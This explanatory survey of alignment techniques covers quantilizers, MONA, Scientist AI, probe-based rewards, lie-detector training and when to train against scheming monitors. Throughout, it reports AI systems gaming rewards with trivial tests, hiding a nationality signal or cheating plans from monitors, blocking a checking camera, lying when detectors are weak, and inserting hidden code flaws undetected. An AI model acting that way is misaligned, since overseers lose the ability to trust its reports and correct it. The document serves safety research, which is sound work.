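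For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest simulating a user with a hidden task and having a second model judge whether the conversation completed it. The assistant would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user, but it would still be rewarded for fooling the judge, so the judge's score is again a proxy. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the framework to agents that can ask their users questions. It represents possible intentions as ordinary sentences and has the agent weigh the value of an answer. In the directory example, a reliable answer is worth 0.6, so the agent should ask unless the interruption does more harm to the user than that.

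Nobody has a general method for learning to play assistance games optimally. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) proposes learning rules for one subclass, communication games, and notes that computing the best pair of strategies is intractable in general. This approach therefore requires developers to use more computation, ask users questions and model those users.

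### Staying close to trusted behaviour

A quantilizer needs no model of the user. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it as an alternative to systems that maximise a score, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that makes money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Developers start from a distribution P over actions that they trust, such as the programs a careful human would write. The quantilizer ranks these actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to P. If M is the score that cuts off the top fraction, then

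Q(a) = P(a)/q if a scores above M, and 0 if it scores below.

Alex Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives a full definition that also divides up actions scoring exactly M.

The definition gives a bound on harm straight away. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under P, so for any harm c that is never negative,

E_Q[c] ≤ E_P[c]/q.

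With q = 0.01 and a base risk of one in a million, a quantilizer's risk can't exceed one in ten thousand, even if the proxy gives its highest scores to the most harmful actions. A KL penalty offers no such protection against rare actions. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, the penalty was small even when a model turned one-in-a-billion outputs into one-in-a-hundred outputs. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could make them no more common than one in ten million.

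The same limit applies to rare successes. If the trusted programmer would solve a hard problem once in a million attempts, the quantilizer solves it at most once in ten thousand. Lowering q to one in a million might make success routine, but the bound on harm would then be 1, which gives no protection. For normally distributed scores, the top 1% average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, whereas the best of a million draws averages about 4.9. A quantilizer therefore suits tasks people can already do fairly well and is a poor way to look for discoveries.

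Developers also need to know that the trusted distribution is safe, and showing that its risk is as low as one in a million would again take millions of trials without a failure. The bound weakens quickly if a system quantilizes each step of a task separately. Two harmful steps could become 100 × 100 times as likely as under the trusted distribution, which would raise a base risk of one in a million to one in a hundred. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this multiplication, but the trusted distribution must then cover whole plans.

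Developers can get a similar guarantee by generating 100 answers from a trusted model and keeping the one with the highest score. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the 100, so its probability is at most 100 times what it was under the trusted model. This method takes 100 times as much computation per answer, and it doesn't produce a network trained to behave this way on its own. How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a researcher replying to comments in a newsletter from Forethought, a research organisation. The guarantee also protects only against harms that are rare in the trusted model's answers. Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell when they kept the best of too many answers, even though the same kind of limit applied.

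*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a method for combining k models when developers don't know which to trust. Developers choose s, the number of models they are willing to rely on, without having to identify them. The algorithm draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and tends to accept it only if enough of the other models could also have produced it. After R rejected answers, it abstains. If k is 3 and s is 2, the algorithm never accepts an answer that only one model could produce, including a harmful answer caused by that model's hidden flaw. Raising R makes the system answer more often but also raises the risk, which is at most R times the average risk of the safest s models. The method fails if the models share a flaw, and it abstains often when good models word their answers differently.

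An impact penalty keeps a system close to a trusted state of the world instead of a trusted distribution of actions. The system maximises

R(s, a) − λ · d(s′, s′₀),

where s′ is the state that follows its action, s′₀ is the state that would have followed if it had done nothing, d measures the difference and λ sets the penalty's strength. The choice of d is the difficult part. If d counts changed files, a coding model loses reward for a large, useful repair but hardly any for changing a single password. Turner's own proposal, attainable utility preservation, instead penalises changes in how well the system could pursue various other goals, so locking users out would be costly because it changes what the system could do later. A penalty of either kind also discourages large changes that people want, and if λ is high enough the system does nothing.

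### Planning only as far as an overseer can follow

Ordinary RL strengthens an early action if it leads to reward later, including when it does so by corrupting the way later steps are scored. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, removes the later reward from the objective. Ordinary RL chooses each action to maximise r(s_i, a_i) plus the expected sum of all future rewards. MONA instead maximises

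r_I(s_i, a_i) + r_A(s_i, a_i),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action led to.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for correct tests, regardless of how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary RL, Gemini 1.5 Flash learned to write correct tests that all had the same expected output, so that trivial code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on good held-out tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote much better code. This pattern appeared across ten runs of each method.

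Suppose that correct tests earn 1 at the first step and passing code earns 1 at the second. Thorough tests lead to code that passes 60% of the time, and trivial tests lead to code that always passes. Ordinary RL favours trivial tests because their expected total reward is 2, compared with 1.6 for thorough tests. MONA counts only the first step's reward and the overseer's approval. If the overseer gives thorough tests 0.5 for approval and trivial ones 0.1, thorough tests score 1.5 and trivial ones 1.1, so MONA favours thorough tests. The overseer only has to see no particular use for a set of tests with identical answers, and doesn't have to detect a plot to exploit the second step.

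Farquhar and colleagues report the same contrast in two other settings. In the first, a model rewrote loan applications and then decided on them, while a monitor watched for references to the applicant's nationality, which helped predict whether the loan would do well. Ordinary RL taught the model to encode the nationality in the rewritten applications, and MONA did not. In the second, an agent in a simple grid world could block a camera that checked its work and then collect a reward twice. The researchers designed all three settings to make multi-step hacking possible, and the two with language models had only two steps each. The results show that the mechanism works, but not how often it would be needed in long coding tasks.

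Farquhar and colleagues prove that, at each step, a MONA agent has an incentive to control the current state and its immediate reward and approval, but not later states or rewards. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action, so MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks such as flattery. It also doesn't remove a hacking habit that a model has learned elsewhere. If the overseer bases its approval on outcomes, multi-step hacking can return. Not using outcomes is an awkward restriction, since they are often the easiest way to find out whether a step was useful.

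MONA can reduce performance because training can't reward a good strategy that no overseer recognises in advance. Experts at first took the Go program AlphaGo's 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol for a blunder, and an overseer of the kind MONA needs would have given it low approval. Noisy approval can still work well, and an overseer with better foresight produces a better policy. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because they thought the risks from incomprehensible strategies were still limited. Their advice predates the large agent incidents of 2026, in which systems took many steps that nobody had approved.

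### Predicting without pursuing a goal

Yoshua Bengio and others go further in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) and propose to build a system that has no goals to pursue. Their "Scientist AI" would explain observations and answer questions about them. One part would generate theories, and another would use them to work out answers, with both keeping track of their uncertainty. In outline, the probability of an answer y to a question x is

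P(y | x, D) = Σ_T P(y | x, T) · P(T | D),

where D is the data and the sum runs over theories T, each weighted by how probable the data make it. A model trained on next-word prediction learns what people would write, which may be false. A Scientist AI is meant to estimate what is true, and to treat what people write as one more observation to explain.

Bengio and others suggest using it to help with research, including on AI safety, and as a guardrail for AI agents. If a coding agent wanted to run a command on a company's servers, the guardrail would estimate the chance of harm and block the command if that chance was too high. For example, if three theories fit the data, with weights of 70%, 25% and 5%, and the chance of harm under them is 0%, 1% and 90%, the weighted average is 4.75%. A guardrail with a limit of 1% would block the command, even though it is harmless under the leading theory.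 A guardrail that used only the leading theory would allow it.

This approach replaces the problem of stating a reward with several others. Someone still has to define harm precisely enough to ask about it. If no theory on the list is close to the truth, the probabilities can be confidently wrong, which is the same weakness Carey found in assistance games. People could also turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would most likely achieve a goal and then taking that action. Predictions can also influence events. For example, a forecast that a software project will fail may lead its backers to withdraw, so training on the accuracy of such forecasts could reward the system for making them come true.

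The 2025 paper argues for a research programme and does not report a working system on the scale of today's agents, so nobody yet knows how much performance the proposed system would lose. By design, the system can't do an agent's work on its own. When it serves as a guardrail, it must make an extra prediction for each proposed action, and a cautious threshold will block some harmless actions. A company could deploy it alongside a capable agent, but that agent would still have been trained on some other objective and might learn to propose actions whose harm the guardrail underestimates.

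### How much a safe objective would have to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines whether developers could avoid these problems by specifying the reward in enough detail. It focuses on "consequentialist" objectives, which score only outcomes and not the actions themselves. In the paper's example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Developers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but a capable agent has too many others for anyone to list.

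In the model, the true reward r* gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1, and the agent maximises a proxy, r̂, with full knowledge of how its environment works. Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. V₀ is the value of the best policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of what people want, such as an untrained agent that does nothing much while people run the grid as usual. V̄ is the value of competently maximising an objective that has nothing to do with what people want, and they expect it to be much lower. An outcome is catastrophic on average if its value falls below a threshold V† between the two. To stay above that threshold, the proxy must contain at least

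I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · KL(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

bits of information about the true reward. The KL term compares two coin flips with those probabilities of heads, σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises the unrelated objective, and p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome has the highest chance.

The KL term grows with the number of bits needed to specify one safe outcome. That outcome may turn out to be unreachable, so the objective must also rank alternatives, and 1/p is roughly the number of safe outcomes it must cover. If V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, the KL term is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the objective then needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is no obstacle. For a real coding agent, Marklund and colleagues expect that a single outcome would take terabytes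 to specify and that the objective would have to cover millions or billions of them. The theorem is proved, but the claim that its requirement is impractical rests on estimates like these.

The result also rests on strong assumptions. The basic theorem treats the values of different outcomes as independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about any other. A second version sorts outcomes into classes. Outcomes in the same class share a value, and the values of different classes are independent. The bound then depends on how easily an agent can reach the most accessible class. Marklund and colleagues argue that this barely helps, because outcomes in the same class are likely to be attainable or unattainable together. But if some broad class of safe outcomes were nearly always within reach, 1/p would be close to 1 and most of the requirement would disappear. The practical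 conclusion depends more on whether human values have such classes, and whether a reward model can learn them, than on any step in the proof.

A third theorem covers agents whose capability is limited by a KL penalty that keeps them near the best uninformed policies. It shows that even a proxy with very little information can beat V₀ under this penalty, provided that some of those policies are better than others in the real environment. So a weak optimiser with a poor objective can be useful when a strong one would be catastrophic. However, the theorem establishes only that a suitable proxy and penalty exist. Developers would still have to find them, and limiting capability rules out some of the most valuable results, such as a cure for cancer that no human knows how to look for.

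The proofs also assume that developers fix the objective before the agent learns about its environment, so they don't cover systems that keep asking people what they want. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such updating would avert catastrophe. Carey's faulty system kept learning from human orders and still chose the plan with a loss of 50, so updating isn't enough by itself.

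## Whether to train on readings of a model's internals or keep them for testing

A coding model that knows its parser is broken can write the same report as one that believes the parser works, so a reward computed only from the wording can't distinguish them. The difference may show in the model's activations, and developers could train on a probe's reading of those. This might make the model honest, but it might also teach the model to lie in ways the probe misses, and developers could then no longer rely on the probe they needed for checking it.

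### A probe as the source of reward

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a small open model from Google, to make fewer false claims. Long factual answers take a lot of work to check, because each one contained about 64 checkable claims and a checker may have to search the web for every one. A model's activations often carry information about how uncertain it is, even when it can't express this in its output, and a probe can read that information with very little compute.

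The researchers started from about 20,000 questions that call for long answers. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much more capable model, pick out the claims in Gemma's answers and look each one up. They trained two monitoring probes on the resulting labels, one to mark where each claim begins and ends and the other to estimate the probability that the claim is false. When that probability is high, Gemma gets a separate prompt to keep, retract or correct the claim and write a suitable response.

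Two more probes grade the responses, one for retractions and one for corrections. The researchers trained them to predict whether Gemini would judge that the response had dealt with the false claim. The reward is

R = p · l · s,

where p is the relevant probe's score, l is a score for legibility and s is a score for staying on topic. The original Gemma supplies l and s by reading the text. Because the scores multiply, garbled text that somehow raised p to 0.95 would still earn only 0.095 if its legibility was 0.1. Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so the researchers also adjusted the reward to keep corrections and retractions at a ratio of about 60 to 40.

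During training, a frozen copy of the original model processes the text that Gemma has written, and the reward probes score the copy's activations. Gemma can therefore earn reward only by writing text that produces the right activations in the copy, not by rearranging its own activations. This is close to ordinary training with a reward model, which is usually a language model with a simple layer on top that turns its last activations into a score.

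A drawback of freezing the copy is that the probes no longer read the model that developers want to know about. This hardly matters for facts, because the two models contain much the same information, and if one is uncertain about a date, the other probably is too. But a coding model might have information from its own test runs that the parser was broken. A frozen copy that read only the final report might show no sign of that information, and a probe on the copy would then miss a lie about the parser in that report.

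The full system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original Gemma. Of those 58 points, 10 came from Gemma making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting corrections and retractions into an answer while Gemma was still writing it, which reduced false claims in the rest of the answer. The last 13 came from responses that successfully corrected or retracted a false claim. These figures depend on generating 32 responses each time and keeping the one the probes scored highest. The untrained Gemma, with the same monitoring and inserted responses, made about 31% fewer false claims, so training and the choice among 32 responses together account for roughly half of the total reduction.

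Gemma became more accurate while making about as many claims. Without inserted responses, its answers contained 63.4 claims on average, compared with 63.6 before training. Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed, apart from a two-point fall on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, and Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,000.

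### What the probes could still detect

Goodfire reports that the monitoring probes could still detect false claims after training. On the trained Gemma's own activations, they caught 56% of all false claims, and 85% of the claims they flagged were false. Training had never rewarded Gemma for escaping these probes, though, so there was no particular reason for them to stop working, which makes the result less reassuring.

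The reward probes are a better test because Gemma was trained to score highly on them. Prasad and colleagues used the probes to choose among 32 responses, once with the frozen copy's activations and once with the trained model's. Gemini judged the chosen responses successful at essentially the same rate in both cases, though the comparison was based on one training run. The share of Gemma's responses that Gemini judged successful also rose during training, which would be surprising if Gemma had learned only to fool the probes.

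Gemini supplied both the labels for the probes and the final verdicts, so this check would miss any mistake that Gemini makes consistently. The researchers audited samples by hand for such mistakes. They conclude that, in this case, the intended behaviour was easier for Gemma to learn than evading the probes, and they accept that more training could change that. A model has little to gain from a false date but may have much more to gain from a false report that earns full marks.

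### Choosing which parts of an update to apply

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes a more ambitious use of internal readings, which it calls intentional design. Goodfire wants developers to see what an example will teach a model before the weights change, and to apply only the lessons they want. Ordinary training teaches the model everything in the example. In the essay's illustration, a model trained on many texts that do basic maths in pirate talk gets better at maths, but also talks like a pirate all the time.

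To separate the lessons, Goodfire compares the gradient with the feature directions of a sparse autoencoder. Let g_t be the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at token t, v_i the direction of feature i, and h_i,t the feature's strength there. Over a text of T tokens, the feature's share of the update is

c_i = (1/T) Σ_t h_i,t (v_i · g_t).

A value far from zero means that the loss is sensitive to this feature, so training will probably change how the model uses it. In the pirate text, the affected features include maths and pirate speech. They also include encouraging language and phrases that begin with "So", which nobody meant to teach. A language model could read the features' descriptions, compare them with a user's complaint or a written constitution, and select which changes to keep. If a coding example handled quoted strings well but copied the expected outputs from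 the tests, the language model could keep the changes that teach string handling and discard those that teach copying.

Discarding a lesson is harder than it sounds. The obvious method is to subtract the unwanted direction v, which has length 1, from the gradient:

g′ = g − (g · v)v.

If the gradient pushes 3 units towards maths and 4 towards pirate speech, and these directions are perpendicular, g′ keeps only the 3 units towards maths. But the training text is still full of pirate speech, so the loss still rewards the model for predicting it, and the model learns to do so through some other direction. Goodfire says that other algorithms avoid this problem. Its general principle is "not fighting backprop" (the standard procedure for computing gradients), which means redirecting what a model learns instead of blocking something the data still reward.

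The essay's main evidence, the hallucination experiment, used probes as a reward and didn't select parts of an update, so it doesn't show that selection works. Faults in the features would also limit selection. If an SAE has one unit for both bug reports and hurried users, a developer can't discard what an example teaches about one without affecting the other. Nor can a developer select a lesson that corresponds to no feature on the list. Goodfire acknowledges that features can also change meaning as the weights change, so descriptions written at the start of training may be wrong by the end.

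### The objection that training teaches concealment

Many alignment researchers think developers should not train on internal readings at all. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes two well-known statements of the objection. (CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes before it answers.) In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, called the practice the most forbidden technique. He thinks developers should train only on a model's final output, never on how the model arrived at it or on the tools that reveal how it did.

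A model can avoid a penalty for detected deception either by not deceiving or by deceiving undetected. The penalty is zero either way, so it doesn't favour honesty over undetected deception, and developers can't use the detector to tell the two apart. OpenAI found something similar when it penalised a coding model for writing about plans to cheat. The model kept cheating, but its written reasoning no longer made this obvious. However, the monitor in that experiment had access only to the reasoning, not the code edits. The commentator Josh Levy suggests that solving the problems honestly might have been easier for the model if the monitor had had access to both.

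If the objection is right, it also applies to ordinary training. Raters can only penalise bad behaviour they recognise, so they end up rewarding bad behaviour that looks good to them. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, accepts this and rejects RLHF for the same reason. He would rather understand a network well enough to write the goal into it directly, which nobody can yet do. Most researchers are willing to train on outputs, so they need a reason to treat activations differently.

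Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, doubts that there is such a reason in principle. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he points out that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour. Internal readings might capture things that outputs can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. He argues that researchers should find out what happens when they train on these readings, not that developers should already do so on frontier models.

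Nanda expects the result to depend on what else the model could learn. Gradient descent tends to take the easiest route to a better score, so fooling the probe only has to be harder than learning the behaviour developers want. This reasoning fits the hallucination results, and it suggests that the method would fail when a test contradicts its specification, as in ImpossibleBench. A coding model can then pass only by cheating, so it has no honest way to get both a pass and a clean reading.

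Kaufmann and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained on written reasoning. They classified each reward for the reasoning as aligned with the reward for the output, in conflict with it, or unrelated to it. Where the two conflicted, training made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, as they had predicted. A penalty for mentioning a cheat conflicts with the reward for the output if the cheat earns full marks, but a reward for legible reasoning probably doesn't conflict with a reward for working code.

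It also matters whether developers add a probe's score to the loss or to an RL reward. If they add it to the loss, gradient descent can compute exactly how to change the activations to lower the score, whereas an RL reward only measures how well each attempt did. Nanda says he doesn't know how much harder using RL makes the probe to fool. One commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* guesses that RL could be worse, because what a model learns through it might also fool probes it wasn't trained against.

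Nanda is more worried about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so than about keeping it fixed. Retraining might make the method more effective, since each new probe would detect what the last one missed. But training would then make the property harder for any probe to read, and developers could end up with a model that no simple probe can read. If they keep the probe fixed, he thinks they can probably train a fresh one afterwards that still reads the property, though nobody has established this.

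Bronson Schoen replies that developers need a detector they haven't used in training. If they train on behaviour, they can still check the model's written reasoning and, if that fails, its activations. If they train on the activations too, they have no earlier stage left to check. He also expects AI companies to adopt any useful technique until someone proves that it causes concealment, which he thinks puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda answers that developers can measure activations in several ways, so if a linear probe stops working, a more complex probe or an activation oracle might still work. He adds that he has yet to see a lie detector he trusts, so developers may be protecting a test that doesn't work well.

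Steven Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about networks trained in the usual way, but he thinks a different design, like that of the human brain, could avoid the problem. A person can feel distress on learning that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system seems to respond to what the person believes. On his account, that reward changes what people want, but their beliefs change only when their predictions turn out to be wrong, so the reward can't directly corrupt the beliefs it depends on.

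A frozen copy gives developers a crude version of this separation, because the reward never changes the network that the probes read. To build the full version, they would have to separate the parameters that hold a language model's beliefs from those that hold its desires, and nobody knows how to do that or whether such a division exists. Even then, a system that happened to act in a way the reading missed would get its reward and become more likely to act that way again. Byrnes has similarly argued that a powerful optimiser will eventually find ways to fool a fixed judge, and that optimisation weak enough to prevent this may be too weak to undo other changes in the model.

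### When training with a lie detector produced honesty

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested how the outcome depends on the detector and the training method. They built a dataset of 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and a company executive asks whether anything unusual has happened. An answer counts as deceptive only if the background facts directly contradict it.

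Their lie detector was a simple probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, trained on 5% of the examples and used only to help label the rest. The simulated raters preferred deceptive answers unless the detector flagged them, so an undetected lie scored 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater with these scores prefers an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie to the truth 12% of the time (the paper gives 5%). They then trained models on these preferences and had GPT-4o judge whether the models' answers were deceptive.

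The incentive to lie depends on how well a model can pick its lies. If the detector catches a share t of ordinary lies, such a lie is worth

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

on average, which is less than the truth's 1 whenever t is above one third. With a detector that catches 57%, an ordinary lie is worth only 0.29. A model that produced only undetected lies would still earn 2 each time. The table shows how often three of the trained models lied.

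| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught | Share of the trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| RL | 95% | 8% |
| RL | 57% | 93% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 82% | 15% |

Under RL, the lying rate jumped to more than 85% of answers when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies. RL lets a model try several answers to each question and learn which ones score best, so it can discover where the detector is weak. Direct preference optimisation uses only the two prepared answers to each question. Models trained that way lied less than 25% of the time with realistic detectors, and the rate rose gradually as the detector got worse.

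The strength of the KL penalty, β, also mattered. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, about 90% of answers were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and the share of deceptive answers fell towards zero as β increased. The penalty mattered much less with a detector that caught about 90% of lies. The penalty favoured honesty here because the reference model was already fairly honest.

Cundy and Gleave recommend using a lie detector in labelling only if it catches more than 90% of relevant lies. They also recommend combining it with strong regularisation towards an honest model, training on prepared answers and separate monitoring. Raising the share of lies caught from about 68% to 91% also raised the share of honest answers flagged from 0.1% to 1%, and in this scheme a careful reviewer has to look at every flagged answer.

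These thresholds may not carry over to larger systems. The experiments used one dataset and models with at most 8 billion parameters, all of which had already received honesty training. Larger models' activations seem easier to read, which would help the detector. But when the researchers used a more accurate reward model in RL, the trained models generally lied more at a given level of detection, and more capable systems may learn equally accurate rewards from less data. Developers of reasoning models also tend to use weaker KL penalties than these experiments needed. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) also found, in a more realistic coding environment, that training against a deception detector can produce either honest models or models that evade it.

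### Rejecting models instead of training them

Developers can use a detector without training on it by discarding any finished model that fails. In Matt MacDermott's example from *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, one model in ten is aligned and the detector is right 90% of the time. A model that passes is then 50% likely to be aligned, and developers must train about 5.6 models on average to get one that passes. If they instead train against the detector until every model passes, the chance that a model is aligned can stay at 10%.

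MacDermott compares this with looking for a French speaker by asking strangers to translate "I want a million pounds". Asking passers-by will probably find a real French speaker. But if a poster first offers a million pounds for the translation, the same test will find people who have looked it up, because they had time and a reason to prepare.

Real developers fall between these cases. They use test results to decide what to try next, so they gradually select for training methods that do well on the test. MacDermott acknowledges this but thinks the effect is much weaker than that of gradient descent, which adjusts every weight towards passing the test. In ordinary machine learning, researchers sometimes tune their methods too closely to a validation set, but this causes far less trouble than training on it.

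The 50% also assumes that each attempt is an independent draw. One commenter thinks it more likely that alignment is either easy, so that many methods work, or hard, so that almost none do. Suppose these cases are equally likely, with one model in five aligned in the easy case and none in the hard case, so that the overall share of aligned models is still one in ten. In the easy case, 26% of models pass, and a model that passes has a 69% chance of being aligned. In the hard case, 10% pass and none is aligned. Developers who keep trying until a model passes will eventually accept one in either case, so their overall chance of ending up with an aligned model is about 35%, not 50%.

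*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* suggests that developers could use a good test on cheap, disposable runs to learn which training methods are bad, instead of rerunning the whole list until something passes. They could also test early, because a weak model may be unable to fake an answer that it could easily fake by the end of training, and its values may still be easier to change.

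### When to train on what a monitor finds

Suppose developers have caught a model scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal while pretending to be aligned. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* works out when they should train this out. The post divides the models that a training process might produce into aligned models (A), weak schemers whose scheming the monitor can detect (W) and strong schemers whose scheming it can't (S). Training against the monitor removes the weak schemers. If it does nothing else, the chance of ending up with a strong schemer becomes

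P(S | training) = P(S) / (P(A) + P(S)).

In the post's example, P(A) is 0.3, P(W) is 0.6 and P(S) is 0.1. Training raises the chance of an aligned model from 30% to 75%, but it also raises the chance of a strong schemer from 10% to 25%.

The hope is that training on detected scheming also makes models more honest in general. Let R be the factor by which training multiplies the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers. The chance of a strong schemer falls or stays the same only if

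R ≥ 1 + P(W)/P(A).

Here the right-hand side is 1 + 0.6/0.3 = 3. Before training there are three aligned models for every strong schemer, and training with R = 3 raises that to nine, so strong schemers still make up 10% of the total. If only 10% of models were weak schemers and 80% were aligned, R would only have to be 1.125. Developers should therefore be more cautious about training when the monitor detects scheming in many separate training runs than when it detects many examples in a single run.

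Nobody knows how to measure R well. Developers could train a model against some monitors and test it with others, but the result might not hold for scheming that none of the monitors detects. The post's author has little evidence that R would reach 3 and so would not train in this example.

That decision counts only the harm from strong schemers. If a weak schemer does h times as much harm as a strong one, the expected harm is 0.1 + 0.6h without training and 0.25 with training that has R = 1, so training is better when h is above 0.25. Monitoring the model during use could keep h low by stopping weak schemers before they do much damage. If developers were about to hand over important decisions to the model with little supervision, h could be close to 1.

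Throwing a model away and restarting whenever a schemer is detected can also increase the chance of getting a strong schemer. A comment under *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* points out that this only removes weak schemers, which is the case where R is 1. Similarly, in MacDermott's example, misaligned models that pass the test make up 9% of all models but 50% of accepted ones. The advantage of restarting is that it only selects among evasive models that would have arisen anyway, whereas training can turn a detectable schemer into an undetectable one.

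Another commenter thinks developers should keep monitors as far from training as possible, because developers have few other ways to detect scheming, and a company that has disabled its most obvious detector can easily claim success. A third disagrees about common, minor misconduct, such as a model deliberately doing poor work, because developers gain little from seeing the same failure again, and removing it would let them rely on the model for safety research.

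Instead of penalising the misconduct they catch, developers can study the evidence and fix the cause. The framework assumes that they can't do this, though its author says that it should ideally come first. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* lists several such fixes. If a coding model has memorised test inputs, developers can repair the tests that let it do so, or leave those attempts out of the training data. They can also have a language model describe the misconduct in general terms, then train on a principle that forbids it. These methods still use what the monitor found, but they give the model less direct reward for avoiding detection.

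### Dividing measures between training and testing

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposes that developers with several measures train on some and keep the others for evaluation. The measures they keep back can still reveal misconduct if they fail in different cases from the ones used in training. Developers might also divide written requirements this way.

Goodfire suggests dividing interpretability tools between training and testing according to how much compute they need. Training involves an enormous number of steps, so it needs tools that use little compute, such as SAEs, transcoders and weight decompositions. Developers have to examine a finished model only once before release, so they can use slower tools for testing, such as activation oracles or AI agents that conduct long investigations. Natural language autoencoders would also suit testing, since they generate hundreds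 of tokens for each activation. Goodfire calls this proposal hypothetical and says it would need extensive testing before anyone used it on a frontier model.

Any such division can fail because different tools can miss the same things. Goodfire notes that the most successful tools so far all make similar assumptions about how networks represent concepts. If training changed a model's deception into a form that didn't fit those assumptions, an SAE used in training and a second SAE kept for testing could both miss it. This is why Goodfire puts more hope in activation oracles and investigating agents, which can learn to read more complicated patterns. But an oracle learns from questions with known answers, which probably wouldn't include deception in the new form.

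To see how much shared blind spots matter, suppose MacDermott's developers have two tests, X and Y, each right 90% of the time when they don't train on it. They can hold both back, or train on X until every model passes and hold back only Y. Suppose also, generously, that training on X raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 30%. The table varies the share of misaligned models passing X that also pass Y.

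| Misaligned models passing X that also pass Y | Hold back both tests | Train on X, hold back Y |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent tests) | 90% aligned, 11.1 attempts | 79% aligned, 2.9 attempts |
| 50% | 64% aligned, 7.9 attempts | 44% aligned, 1.6 attempts |
| 100% (same blind spots) | 47% aligned, 5.8 attempts | 28% aligned, 1.0 attempts |

If the tests are independent, training on X lowers confidence that an accepted model is aligned by 11 percentage points but saves about eight training runs. Many developers would accept that if each run cost billions of dollars. If the tests share all their blind spots, Y rejects only a few aligned models and no misaligned ones. Developers would then nearly always accept the first model they trained, with less than a one in three chance that it was aligned, and the high pass rate would look like success.

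Using different kinds of measure in training may also make evasion harder. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to put hidden flaws in code without alerting a monitor. One monitor read only the code, and another also read the model's reasoning. When trained against either monitor alone, the model learned to use its reasoning to succeed more often. When trained against both, it could no longer do this without alerting the monitor that read its reasoning. The post presents this as a sign that developers might safely train against a sufficiently varied set of measures. But the experiment covers only one model and one kind of sabotage, and training on every available measure would leave none for checking the result.

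For a coding model, developers could reasonably train on a frozen reading of factual claims, because they can check many of those claims against documentation or by running the code. They have more reason to keep readings of whether the model believes its own report or suspects it is being tested, since they have few other ways to find out. Before relying on this split, they could train a small model on the first kind of reading and measure how much worse the second kind becomes at detecting known misconduct.

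## Ways to justify a choice of objective in advance

Developers often choose an objective by trial and error, training on one and adjusting it until the system's behaviour looks right. A flaw can survive this process if it causes no trouble while they are watching. Some researchers want developers to argue for an objective before they train on it, or at least to test the argument before they release the system. Their proposals are easiest to compare on a single case, a self-driving car whose goal is to "drive safely and comfortably". The example comes from *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), which notes that nobody knows how to express this goal fully as a loss.

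### Deriving the reward from the goal

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews the rewards in 19 research papers on driving. In 13 of them, the reward encouraged habits that usually lead to good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Rewarding habits can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the system can reach, so developers may mistake it for an improvement. The standard advice is to reward outcomes and let the system work out how to achieve them.

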